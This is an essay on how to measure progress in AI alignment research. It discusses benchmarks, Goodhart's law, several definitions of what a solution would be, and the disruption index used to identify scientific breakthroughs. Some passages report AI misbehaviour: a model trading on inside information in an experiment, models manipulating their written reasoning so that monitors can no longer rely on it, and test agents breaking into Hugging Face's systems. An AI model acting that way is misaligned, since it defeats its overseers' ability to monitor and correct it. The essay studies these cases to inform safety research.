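# How to measure research progress on AI alignment when nobody agrees what a solution looks like

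## What does a measure of research progress need?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including where the developers cannot check the work. Most of the difficulty is in those cases. A developer can test a short sorting program by running it and seeing whether the list comes out in order. It is much harder to check a million lines of code, or a strategy that will take ten years to play out, so the developer has to trust much of the work, and a system with different aims could produce something that looks right to everyone who reads it. Alignment researchers train models to follow instructions, search their internal workings for signs of deception, set up tests that tempt them to misbehave, and try to work out in theory what would keep a very capable system pursuing its developers' goals. AI companies, governments and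 charities fund this research and want to know whether it is making progress.

Other fields often answer that question with a progress metric, a number whose rise people take to show that research is getting closer to its goal. Solar engineers have the efficiency of a cell. Cancer researchers have, among other things, the share of patients alive after five years. Alignment researchers have plenty of numbers and no agreement that any of them does this job. To see why, it helps to spell out what a working metric relies on:

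- A target, meaning a statement of what would have to be true for the research to have succeeded.
- An observable, something people can measure today that should move as the distance to the target shrinks.
- A check that the observable really does track that distance.
- A date for the check, early enough that somebody can still act on what it shows.

People rarely write down the date when they will check a measure against real results, because in most research that check is part of the ordinary work. A solar engineer, for example, puts the panel on a roof and reads the meter.

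### Proxies, and what goes wrong with them

Chess shows how these parts fit together. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) pointed out that the "best move" in a position has an exact meaning in principle, but that in practice a program has to maximise an approximate evaluation function, a formula that scores positions by, say, adding up the value of the pieces. The formula is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The result of the game is the ground truth, the independently known right answer against which a programmer can check the formula. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what people say it measures. Here it is how reliably a higher score goes with winning, which a programmer can determine from a few thousand games. Counting pieces has some validity, since the player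 with more of them usually wins. But Simon noted that the highest-scoring move can still be far from the winning one. For example, a program that only counts pieces will take a free pawn even if doing so lets its opponent checkmate it two moves later.

Piece-counting has that flaw from the start, whereas Goodhart's law concerns measures that work well until somebody tries to control something with them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The quantity of money and the level of spending might move together for years, but when a government restricts the kinds of lending that it counts as money, banks have a reason to move business into kinds that it does not count, and the old relation stops holding. The popular version is that a measure which becomes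 a target ceases to be a good measure. A check on a progress metric made before the pressure began may no longer hold afterwards, so somebody has to keep repeating the check.

### Mathematics: an answer key

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, nearly meets all four requirements. Mathematicians wrote several hundred hard problems for it, almost all of them unpublished, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours and the hardest would take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model under test submits a small program that returns its answer, and gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The target is a full score, the observable is the current score, and checking an answer against the key takes seconds.

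Scores on the hardest part, Tier 4, rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the original set, in which models faced 48 private problems, reports 2% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro later that year. Network errors and time-outs affected eight of the problems in Grok 4's run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in two separate runs, solving six problems each time but not all the same six, which gives some idea of the noise. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports a score of 98%.

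Those figures don't form a single trend, because Epoch AI changed the problems before the last one, which is also OpenAI's own number. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 were repaired or removed. So even in about the most favourable case, much of the ground truth was wrong for more than a year. The benchmark could be corrected because mathematicians agree on what an error is and didn't first have to settle what mathematics is for.

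FrontierMath also has a safeguard against Goodhart's law. OpenAI paid for the test and can see 28 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 hidden. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it can see, they should do better on those than on the hidden ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, and Epoch AI did not find the gap statistically significant. This comparison is useful and easy to make, though with samples this small it rules out only gross inflation of the scores.

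A measure of progress also needs to be valid. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a whole number or some other compact expression, because these are easy to grade. But much of what mathematicians do is prove things, and a model might find the right number without being able to prove that it is right. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer test by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this by asking AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The proofs must be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Astra scored 3% on a budget of $300 per problem. The test needs no answer key because Lean can verify a correct proof even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. Alignment researchers have no answer key either, and that alone would not stop them from measuring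 progress, but they also lack a tool like Lean for checking proposed solutions.

### Physics: no finish line

Nobody can write a list of questions whose answers would complete a mature science such as physics. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn was willing to drop the idea that science has a goal. He compared science to biological evolution, arguing that it develops from what people knew before and need not be approaching one complete and true account of nature.

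A mature science has a paradigm, Kuhn's word for the theories, methods and model solutions that a research community shares. Members of the community agree on which problems matter and what counts as solving one, so a solved problem counts as progress more or less automatically. Kuhn wrote that when competing schools dispute each other's foundations, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within a school. He used painting as an example. For centuries, critics regarded painting as a cumulative discipline, in which inventions such as foreshortening and chiaroscuro (modelling by light and shade) brought pictures steadily closer to nature. They could do so because everyone took representation to be the goal. Once painters gave up that goal, painting and science came to look like quite different activities.

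Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, a term derived from Kuhn for a field without shared problems, methods and standards of success. If they are right, Kuhn's account predicts that each school will be able to point to advances that other schools doubt were advances.

Physicists can also label their successes once the outcome is known. Kuhn pointed out that a scientific revolution ends in total victory for one camp, which trains the next generation and is unlikely to describe the result as anything less than progress. He still thought the label meant something, because specialists are reluctant to accept a new paradigm unless it seems to resolve a recognised problem that nothing else can and promises to keep most of the old paradigm's problem-solving ability. Physicists can wait for this judgment, because if specialists need thirty years to settle which of two theories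 was the advance, the harm is mostly some wasted careers.

Kuhn mentions another advantage that alignment researchers lack. Because society largely leaves scientists alone, they can pick problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Engineers and many doctors have to work on urgent problems whether or not the tools to solve them exist. Alignment researchers are in the same position, so a count of solved puzzles would probably make the field look slow even if its researchers were doing everything right.

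### Alignment: a disputed target and a late check

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Readers who doubt that Astra is the most intelligent at mathematics can ask which test OpenAI used, and mathematicians can examine the problems. But to check the claim about alignment, they first have to decide what the test should be.

Simon called problems like this ill-structured. A well-structured problem has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. It also has other features, including possible moves that the solver can represent and effects of those moves that the solver can predict. An ill-structured problem falls short on one or more of these. Simon thought the boundary was vague, but he put river-crossing puzzles near the well-structured end and designing a house near the ill-structured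 end. The client names a budget and a number of rooms, and the architect thinks of most of the other requirements while designing the house.

An architect copes by splitting the job into parts (heating, roof, wiring), each of which is well structured while he works on it. Alignment researchers do much the same. One group builds a detector for a certain kind of lie, another develops a way to train models on tasks that are hard to grade, and each part can have its own test, with scores that rise. But a house can pass every test the architect remembered to apply and still be bad, because, as Simon warned, a solution to one part may undo the solution to another, and some requirements may never occur to anyone.

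He also noticed that drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. The first heavy rain reveals a leak, and somebody can then mend the roof. In alignment, the equivalent of the finished building is a system more capable than the people overseeing it. Researchers work with the systems they have, and they may not learn how far their results carry over until somebody has built the stronger one. Even then, checking is difficult, because in the case that matters most, developers cannot tell whether the work is good and have no independent right answer to compare it with.

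In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) described an even worse class of problem, which they called wicked. They had social policy in mind, such as how to deal with crime or where to put a motorway. A wicked problem has no stopping rule, meaning no point at which the work is done, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. People in a pluralistic society also disagree about what the public good is, so Rittel and Webber denied that a policy could be meaningfully correct or false.

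How much of alignment is a wicked problem depends on what alignment includes. Whether a system pursues what its developers intend is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle, and Simon's account fits it better. Whose intentions should count and how much risk the public should bear are wicked questions in the full sense. Part of the disagreement over what counts as solving alignment is about whether a definition has to answer those two questions.

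### Progress in what, and for which decision?

People also use "progress" to mean different things, including new published results, growth in the field's knowledge, and improvements in the safety of systems people use. Suppose a team publishes a training method that halves the rate at which a model lies on some test. The field knows more once other teams have reproduced the result and understand roughly why the method works, or have discovered that it only taught the model to recognise the test. The systems people use become safer only if a company adopts the method and it still works outside the laboratory. Any of these kinds of progress can happen without the others. A careful demonstration that a popular method fails adds to knowledge without immediately making any product safer. A company that finally applies a five-year-old technique may make its product much safer while teaching the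 field almost nothing, and a metric based on publications would not count that improvement.

What a measure needs also depends on how the score will be used. A researcher choosing between two variants of a method needs a quick signal that is right more often than not, since she will run another experiment next week and a mistake loses her only a few days. The old FrontierMath was good enough for this. Although two in five of its problems had errors, a model that scored 38% was almost certainly better than one that scored 2%.

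Someone dividing money among research groups also needs scores that are comparable across different kinds of work and that stay accurate after every group has learned that its budget depends on them. Goodhart's law has its strongest effect here, because the groups have both a motive to raise their scores and plenty of time to find out how.

Deciding whether to deploy a system demands still more of a measure, because a ranking is not enough. A new version that lies half as often as the old one may still lie too often to release. The company needs to know how often the new version will lie in situations that the test did not contain. The faulty answer key would have mattered a great deal here, because a score of 38% on a set with that many errors leaves it unclear how many such problems the model could really solve. Mistakes can also be permanent. Simon remarked that a move on the real chessboard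 differs from a move in analysis because the player cannot take it back. A company can withdraw a product from sale, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

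## Is it true that nobody can say what a solution to alignment looks like?

Several researchers have described what a solution would look like, some in detail. Each description is a solution criterion, the target that a progress metric needs, but criteria that anybody could check are much harder to find.

### Carlsmith's four conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives one of the most detailed definitions. It concerns superintelligent AI, by which he means AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible. He counts the problem as solved when four conditions hold:

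- Safety: the world has avoided a "loss of control", in which AI systems take power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to have, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.
- Benefits: some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases.
- Creation: somebody has built superintelligent AI agents, systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals.
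- Elicitation: people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Carlsmith counts an outcome without Safety as a failure, Safety without Benefits as a "costly non-failure", and Safety with Benefits as a "victory". He also distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and from handling it. People avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. For example, they might trust the agents only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment.

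Avoiding the problem and handling it can both count as success if the benefits come from elsewhere, such as large numbers of fast AI systems that are only slightly better than people, or digital copies of human brains. So a metric that tracked only progress toward solving the problem would miss work that made it easier to avoid.

The definition is also weaker than it sounds. The benefits condition requires only access, so a society that could use superintelligence to cure cancer but doesn't still meets it. Carlsmith doesn't require that the same methods work on more capable systems, that a careful company can keep up with a reckless one, or that control lasts. One company could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue system from another company is about to take over. He accepts this because a company that met his conditions could ask its own superintelligent systems for help with the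 remaining problems.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay changes a definition first drafted in notes from 2024. The notes treated solving the problem as a special case of handling it, whereas the essay treats the two as mutually exclusive. The notes also required only that people could get a significant portion of the benefits from some of the superintelligent agents, while the essay requires access to the agents' main beneficial capabilities. An agent that people could trust only with mathematics might have met the first definition, if mathematics brought enough benefits, but it fails the second. Anyone scoring the field against Carlsmith's definition would have had to lower the score in 2025, even if nothing about AI had changed.

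Of the four conditions, creation is the easiest to check, since people can compare a system with human experts. Safety is easier to disprove than to confirm. Carlsmith thinks a typical loss of control would be flagrant, with violence or coercion that nobody could miss. But a system waiting for a better opportunity to take control looks the same as one that would never try, so a year without incident is weak evidence of safety.

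Elicitation is harder still. Carlsmith defines it by the performance people would get if the AI were trying its best to do the task in the way they wanted. Suppose a superintelligent agent designs a cancer drug that works in 40% of patients. Doctors can measure the 40%, but they can't tell whether the agent knew of another drug that would have worked in 90%, because only the agent can show them what it could do at its best. The definition therefore makes some failures easy to recognise but provides no test for success. Nobody can apply it in full until somebody has built the system.

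### Smaller targets

In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith contrasts his definition with a much smaller target: building an AI that does one limited task requiring extremely advanced technology, with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. He sets this target aside because he wants to describe something closer to a solution to the whole problem.

People can see whether the AI did the task, so the small target looks easier to check, but they can't see whether the risk was above or below 50%. There is only one attempt, and everyone surviving it would be unsurprising at a risk of either 40% or 60%. The figure would have to come from an argument made beforehand, and survival would not show whether that argument was sound.

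Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, proposes a different intermediate target. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence, so researchers don't have to do it directly. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that planned to build such a model and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years (by 2027), according to the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

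This target has an advantage over Carlsmith's, because people could check much of it before a superintelligence exists. Leike argues that alignment researchers will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since it will be working in their own field. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the plan is good, but warns in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems it is supposed to solve.

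### A panel of fifteen experts

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and tried to estimate when somebody would solve alignment. Very few had thought about the date before, and those who gave one settled on roughly 2037. The write-up proposed asking a panel of 15 recognised experts in AI safety to judge any proposed solution. The experts would say how certain they were that the method would make transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) increase human flourishing, assuming a release within five years and no malicious use. The method would pass if their average certainty exceeded a threshold, which the write-up left as "X%".

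Unlike Carlsmith's conditions, this test could be run next month. Somebody would have to choose the experts and fill in the X, and both choices matter a great deal. The same group collected published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, which ranged from 0.00002% to 90%, although they covered different periods and outcomes. With a spread that wide, the choice of panel would largely determine the result. The average also hides how the experts disagree. If fourteen of them are 95% certain and the fifteenth is 5% certain because she has found a fatal flaw, the average is 89%, the same as if all fifteen had said 89%.

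The panel measures agreement among experts. That agreement is evidence about the method to the extent that the experts understand the subject, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system against which to test their judgments. Better ways of questioning them might make their answers more consistent, but wouldn't show whether those answers are right.

### Is misalignment impossible to measure?

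Some philosophers doubt that a better criterion would help. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle" for sufficiently complex objectives.

LaCroix argues that trying to benchmark alignment on complex tasks is circular. A benchmark needs a formal standard, so measuring the gap between the objective developers gave a system and the one they had in mind would require writing down the intended objective. The gap exists because nobody could do that, so the developers used a proxy. If they could measure the gap reliably, they could use that measure to design a better proxy, but they can't do this for complex tasks.

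He illustrates the problem with predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which mostly show where the police have been. It sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold's objective is narrow and easy to formalise, and few people have conflicting interests in it.

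The difficulty is real, but the conclusion is too strong. LaCroix himself can tell that the policing software is misaligned, and in which direction, without a formula for good policing, because he knows that arrest records track police activity better than they track crime. Similarly, developers don't need a complete account of their intentions to know that an AI system has violated them by copying itself out of their computers or lying to them about what it can do. LaCroix could accept all this, since his claim is about how large the gap is, and one violation shows only that it is larger than zero.

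We can sometimes tell which of two models is better aligned without knowing the full objective either. If one model commits every kind of violation less often than the other and is no worse in any other respect, it is better aligned, however much weight we give to each kind.

Real comparisons are seldom this clear. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, calls Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, replied that this was true in some ways and perhaps false in others. He would have preferred a precise statement, such as that Astra shows about 50% less misaligned behaviour in typical tasks. People could check that claim, but it is narrower. And if a new model lies less often than the old one but breaks out of its test environment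 more often, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each behaviour. That decision requires part of the full objective, so it runs into LaCroix's difficulty again.

The last step of his argument is weaker. A measure can exist and still be useless for building a better proxy because it takes too much work to apply. A committee might spend a month on a single decision by an AI system and reach a sound verdict on whether the system did what its developers wanted. The committee wouldn't need a formula for the developers' intentions, because it could show the developers the decision and ask. But nobody could run that committee on the millions of outputs that a model produces in training.

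That only works while the developers understand what they are looking at. Hubinger says researchers have ground truth as long as a person can read a record of what the model did and see whether anything is wrong, but lose it once the system is smarter than the person. So an overseer who can't tell whether the system has met its objective may be a bigger obstacle to measurement than a complicated objective.

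None of this answers LaCroix's separate argument that a system is always aligned with somebody in particular, so software can serve the company that sells it while harming the people it is used on. He therefore calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake, and would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. Defining alignment by what developers intend specifies whom the system should serve, but doesn't justify choosing developers.

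### Do researchers agree on the goal?

If alignment is preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense, researchers should disagree about what success is. Forum users credit Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, with the objection that researchers mostly agree. Kuhn wrote largely about fields that aim at discovery, such as physics, whereas alignment researchers are trying to build one particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. According to this objection, they broadly agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, so complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are a better guide than Kuhn's case studies.

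Researchers can at least describe failure. Leike, Hubinger, Pachocki and Carlsmith all want to avoid a future in which AI systems have taken control from people who did not want to give it up, and each of them could recognise that future without a theory.

They agree less about what counts as success. Apollo's engineers had to put a man on the Moon and bring him back alive, and anyone could see whether they had. "Good for humanity" is a much less specific goal. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to good principles in unfamiliar situations. He thinks the second matters more in the long run, and he wants an AI that acts with "love for humanity". Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower standard in his 2024 notes. By that standard, people could solve the problem by keeping superintelligent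 systems under control and getting good work out of them, even if the systems never shared human values.

Suppose a company built a superintelligence that did excellent work only because its restraints held. By the standard of Carlsmith's notes, the company might have solved the problem, but Pachocki would probably say the part he cares about most was still missing. They would agree that nobody had died but disagree about whether research should continue. Kwa's objection therefore shows that the goal is less disputed than the word "preparadigmatic" suggests, but the goal is still too loosely specified for engineers to build to.

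### How much had researchers solved by 2026?

By early 2026 some researchers thought that most of the work was done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his AI safety job in December 2025, saying there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he writes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice", but adds that he is not fully convinced. On his profile page for MATS, a research training programme, he calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" and says the remaining risk is in future ones.

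Part of Garriga-Alonso's evidence is an experiment in which a model played a stock trader under pressure to make money and traded illegally on inside information. Misbehaviour fell to almost 0% when the researchers strongly discouraged it in the model's instructions, and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model had been trying to guess what its employers wanted. He concedes that today's systems may be too weak to attempt anything worse, but he argues that they are also too weak to hide such plans in the reasoning they write out before acting, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover there.

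Pachocki's essay makes that answer less reassuring. He reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

Leike is hopeful too. He wrote in a January 2026 essay that he had never been more optimistic. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than its older ones in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He says that aligning systems people can't follow is still an unsolved problem.

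David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in the same month, Transformer reports. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, but a person could accept it without thinking that anyone had solved alignment. Even 5% may still be too high. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI whom Transformer also cites, says companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors, while Dalrymple's estimate fell by a factor of between five and ten.

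On the other side, Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Akshita Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger led the company's Alignment Science team by then. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence if they build one "without more robust alignment". Pachocki wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

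The two camps are closer than they sound. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned", and Leike considers the superintelligent case unsolved. They mainly disagree about how much we can infer about superintelligence from current models. Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If researchers only have to train away faults they can see, alignment is about as hard as the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to manage it. He thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out Apollo-level difficulty, because the situations that would reveal it haven't arisen. For example, developers have done little training on tasks that would reward a system for gathering resources and power, such as running a business for years.

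The hopeful statements by Leike and Dalrymple also predate July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that those agents followed a rule against manipulating people while ignoring the spirit of other values they had learned. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who, after the break-in, gave up hoping for alignment by default.

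### Which criteria have a test?

| Criterion | What would people observe? | Who would judge? | When? | Is there a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem (Carlsmith) | Superintelligent agents do their best work for people, who stay in control | He names nobody | After somebody builds such agents | For some failures only |
| Handling the problem (Carlsmith) | The agents work safely on limited tasks | He names nobody | After somebody builds such agents | For tasks whose results people can verify |
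| Avoiding the problem (Carlsmith) | Nobody has built superintelligent agents | Anyone who can inspect AI developers | Now | Roughly |
| One limited task, under 50% risk of killing everyone | The AI does the task and people survive | The survivors | After the attempt | For the task, not for the risk |
| Automated alignment researcher (Leike) | An AI does alignment research as well as people do, and deserves more trust | Alignment researchers | Before superintelligence | For much of the work, not for the trust |
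| Panel of 15 experts (2022) | Average certainty passes a threshold | The panel | Before release | Yes, of agreement |
| "Aligned enough, for whom, at what cost" (LaCroix) | Affected people can inspect, contest and change a system | Public institutions and affected groups | Continuously | No single one |
| Alignment sufficient for further scaling (Pachocki) | A developer meets shared safety bars | Auditors, governments or international bodies | Before each increase in scale | Not until somebody sets the bars |

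Two of these tests could give an answer today, but we would learn little about research from either. The panel would report only what experts believe. The world already passes the test for avoiding the problem, and it would have passed in 1950, before anyone did alignment research.

Solving the problem, the 50% target and Pachocki's bar are all defined mainly in words. Pachocki's bar needs the least further work, because auditors could begin once somebody had agreed on the numbers, but they would still have to determine which numbers track alignment. For now, the judges often work for the companies that build the systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes Leike as one of the key people who will decide whether researchers have solved the relevant technical problems.

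Leike's criterion comes closest to checking the right thing early, but it lacks a way to test whether the AI can be trusted. A commenter on his essay explained why reading the AI's work might not provide one. Human science corrects its mistakes partly because separate groups make different ones and criticise each other, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. These would include small misjudgements throughout every piece of work about which results to plot and which patterns to report, so a human reviewer would have no single place to look for them.

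## How do mature fields decide which work was a breakthrough?

Scientists in mature fields have never agreed on a definition of a breakthrough either, as Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan point out in *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*. But testing a measure of scientific progress requires a list of known breakthroughs. Researchers who study science statistically take that list from the judgments of others, such as prize committees, journal editors and experts in the field, and treat those judgments as ground truth. Nearly all of the judgments come years after the work, when the judges know what it led to.

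### Who supplies the labels

Most of these studies use Nobel Prizes to identify breakthroughs. Committees very rarely reward a discovery within ten years, according to research cited by Winnink and colleagues, so breakthroughs are usually identified late. The prizes also go to people rather than papers, so someone still has to decide which paper reported the prizewinning work.

Journals supply a second kind of label. In 2008, the editors of *Physical Review Letters* marked the journal's fiftieth anniversary with a list of milestone papers. The newest was from 2001, so the editors had at least seven years to see what became of each one. *Physical Review E* published a similar list in 2015, covering papers from 1993 to 2004. The magazine *Science* chooses sooner, naming a Breakthrough of the Year every December.

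Researchers can also ask experts to nominate papers, or ask authors about their own.

These labels overlap. In one study, 49 of 87 milestone papers from the *Physical Review Letters* list had also earned a Nobel Prize. Checking an index against both lists therefore largely repeats the same test.

### The disruption index

Researchers have tested the disruption index against these labels more often than any other measure. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017 to separate inventions that make older technology obsolete from inventions that reinforce it. Citation counts can't separate them, since both kinds may be cited often. Lingfei Wu and colleagues applied the index to scientific papers in 2019.

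The idea is that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite the paper and stop citing what it built on. To score a paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

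The index is then:

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose that 90 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 100 cite only the references. The score is (90 − 10) / (90 + 10 + 100) = 80 / 200 = 0.40. If R, the number that cite only the references, were zero, the score would be 0.80. So R lowers the score of a paper whose references are still cited without it.

Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score is supposed to indicate a disruptive paper and a negative one a consolidating paper, which strengthens the work it builds on. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) compares two biology papers with about the same number of citations. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%, while a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%.

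*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) illustrates a flaw in the formula by swapping the first two counts. With F = 10, B = 90 and R = 0, the score is −0.80. Adding 100 papers that cite only the references should make the paper look less disruptive, but it raises the score to −0.40, because R appears only in the denominator and a larger R moves every score towards zero.

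R also makes the index depend on popularity. Take a paper with F = 9, B = 1 and R = 100. As in the first example, nine in ten of the papers that cite it don't cite its references, but it scores only 0.07 because it has a tenth of the citations. Most papers are likewise cited far less than their references. Lin and colleagues found that a typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. They conclude that the index mainly measures whether a paper has displaced that one reference. Watson and Crick's paper displaced its most-cited reference, in which Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed a rival model of DNA with three strands instead of two.

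Gaps in the data can also produce high scores. If a database contains none of a paper's references, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Leibel and Bornmann mention a 1937 paper that collected three citations in forty years and scored 1 throughout, because the database listed no references for it.

### Do prizewinning papers score higher?

Wu and colleagues thought disruption scores could identify breakthroughs. They compared 877 Nobel papers from 1902 to 2009 with about 3.4 million other papers from the same journals and years, according to Leibel and Bornmann's review. The Nobel papers' average score was 0.10, which would place a paper among the 2% most disruptive.

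Later studies changed the comparison and got different answers. Wei and colleagues (2020) paired each of 557 Nobel papers with a random paper from the same issue of the same journal. The average scores were nearly the same, at 0.236 for the Nobel papers and 0.239 for the others. Wei and colleagues (2023) compared 164 Nobel papers from 1964–2000 with all 9,034 other papers from the same issues. After adjustment for the number of authors and references, the Nobel papers scored 0.07 higher.

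S. Wang and colleagues (2023) took 268 papers by winners of the Nobel Prize or the Lasker Award, a medical prize, and matched each with five papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and almost the same number of citations. They tested five versions of the index, and in all five, papers with higher scores were less likely to be prize papers. For the basic index this could easily have been chance (p = 0.125), but for two of the other versions it was statistically significant.

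Part of the disagreement comes from including old papers. Wu's study and the 2020 study by Wei's group both use data going back to the early twentieth century. Databases are missing many references for papers from that period, which inflates their scores. Leibel and Bornmann therefore consider the two 2023 studies more reliable, but those two also contradict each other.

A paper's disruption score also depends on when it is measured. Liang and colleagues (2022) tracked the scores of 646 Nobel papers and 653 papers from the same journals and years as citations came in. Nobel papers collect citations for decades, and their scores change as the citations accumulate. Prizewinning papers in medicine took longer to reach a positive score than those in physics, and papers from after 1980 took longer than older ones. The same paper can therefore look consolidating after five years and disruptive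 after twenty, which is a problem for a field as young as alignment.

The choice of citation window can reverse a general conclusion. Wu's group had reported that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones. Other researchers counted only the first five years of citations and found the opposite. Lin and colleagues report that when Wu's group reran that analysis with longer windows, small teams again appeared more disruptive, with the turning point at ten years.

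The most damaging test of the disruption index comes from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. They shuffled the citation network so that citations no longer depended on what a paper contains, keeping only each paper's number of citations and references and the gaps in years between papers. The Nobel papers still scored high, and were even more concentrated in the top 10% than in the real network. Their high scores therefore seem to come largely from how many citations and references they have. When Kim and colleagues controlled for citation counts, the index did not significantly predict which papers had won a Nobel Prize (302 papers) or appeared on a list of physics milestones (278 papers), but citation counts predicted both.

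I would expect this from the example with F = 9, since a paper needs many citations before its score can get far from zero. It also helps explain S. Wang's result, because his group matched prize papers with equally popular ones.

The index does somewhat better on milestone lists. Among 44,812 papers in *Physical Review Letters*, Bornmann and Tekles (2021) found that the 39 milestones scored about 0.15 higher than comparable papers. A version that counts a later paper in B only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references did even better. But in *Physical Review E*, where only 21 papers were milestones, the difference on the basic index was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

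Kim and colleagues also explain why some famous papers score very badly. Suppose two teams make the same discovery and publish it at about the same time, and 100 later papers cite both teams and nothing older. Each team's paper has F = 100 and B = 0, so each scores 1. If the first team had cited the second team's paper, that paper would be one of the first paper's references. All 100 later papers would then move from F to B, and the first team's score would fall from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues compared the index with a new measure they had developed. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures differed most all involved either simultaneous discoveries like this one or a single discovery that its authors had spread over two papers.

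### Asking experts and authors

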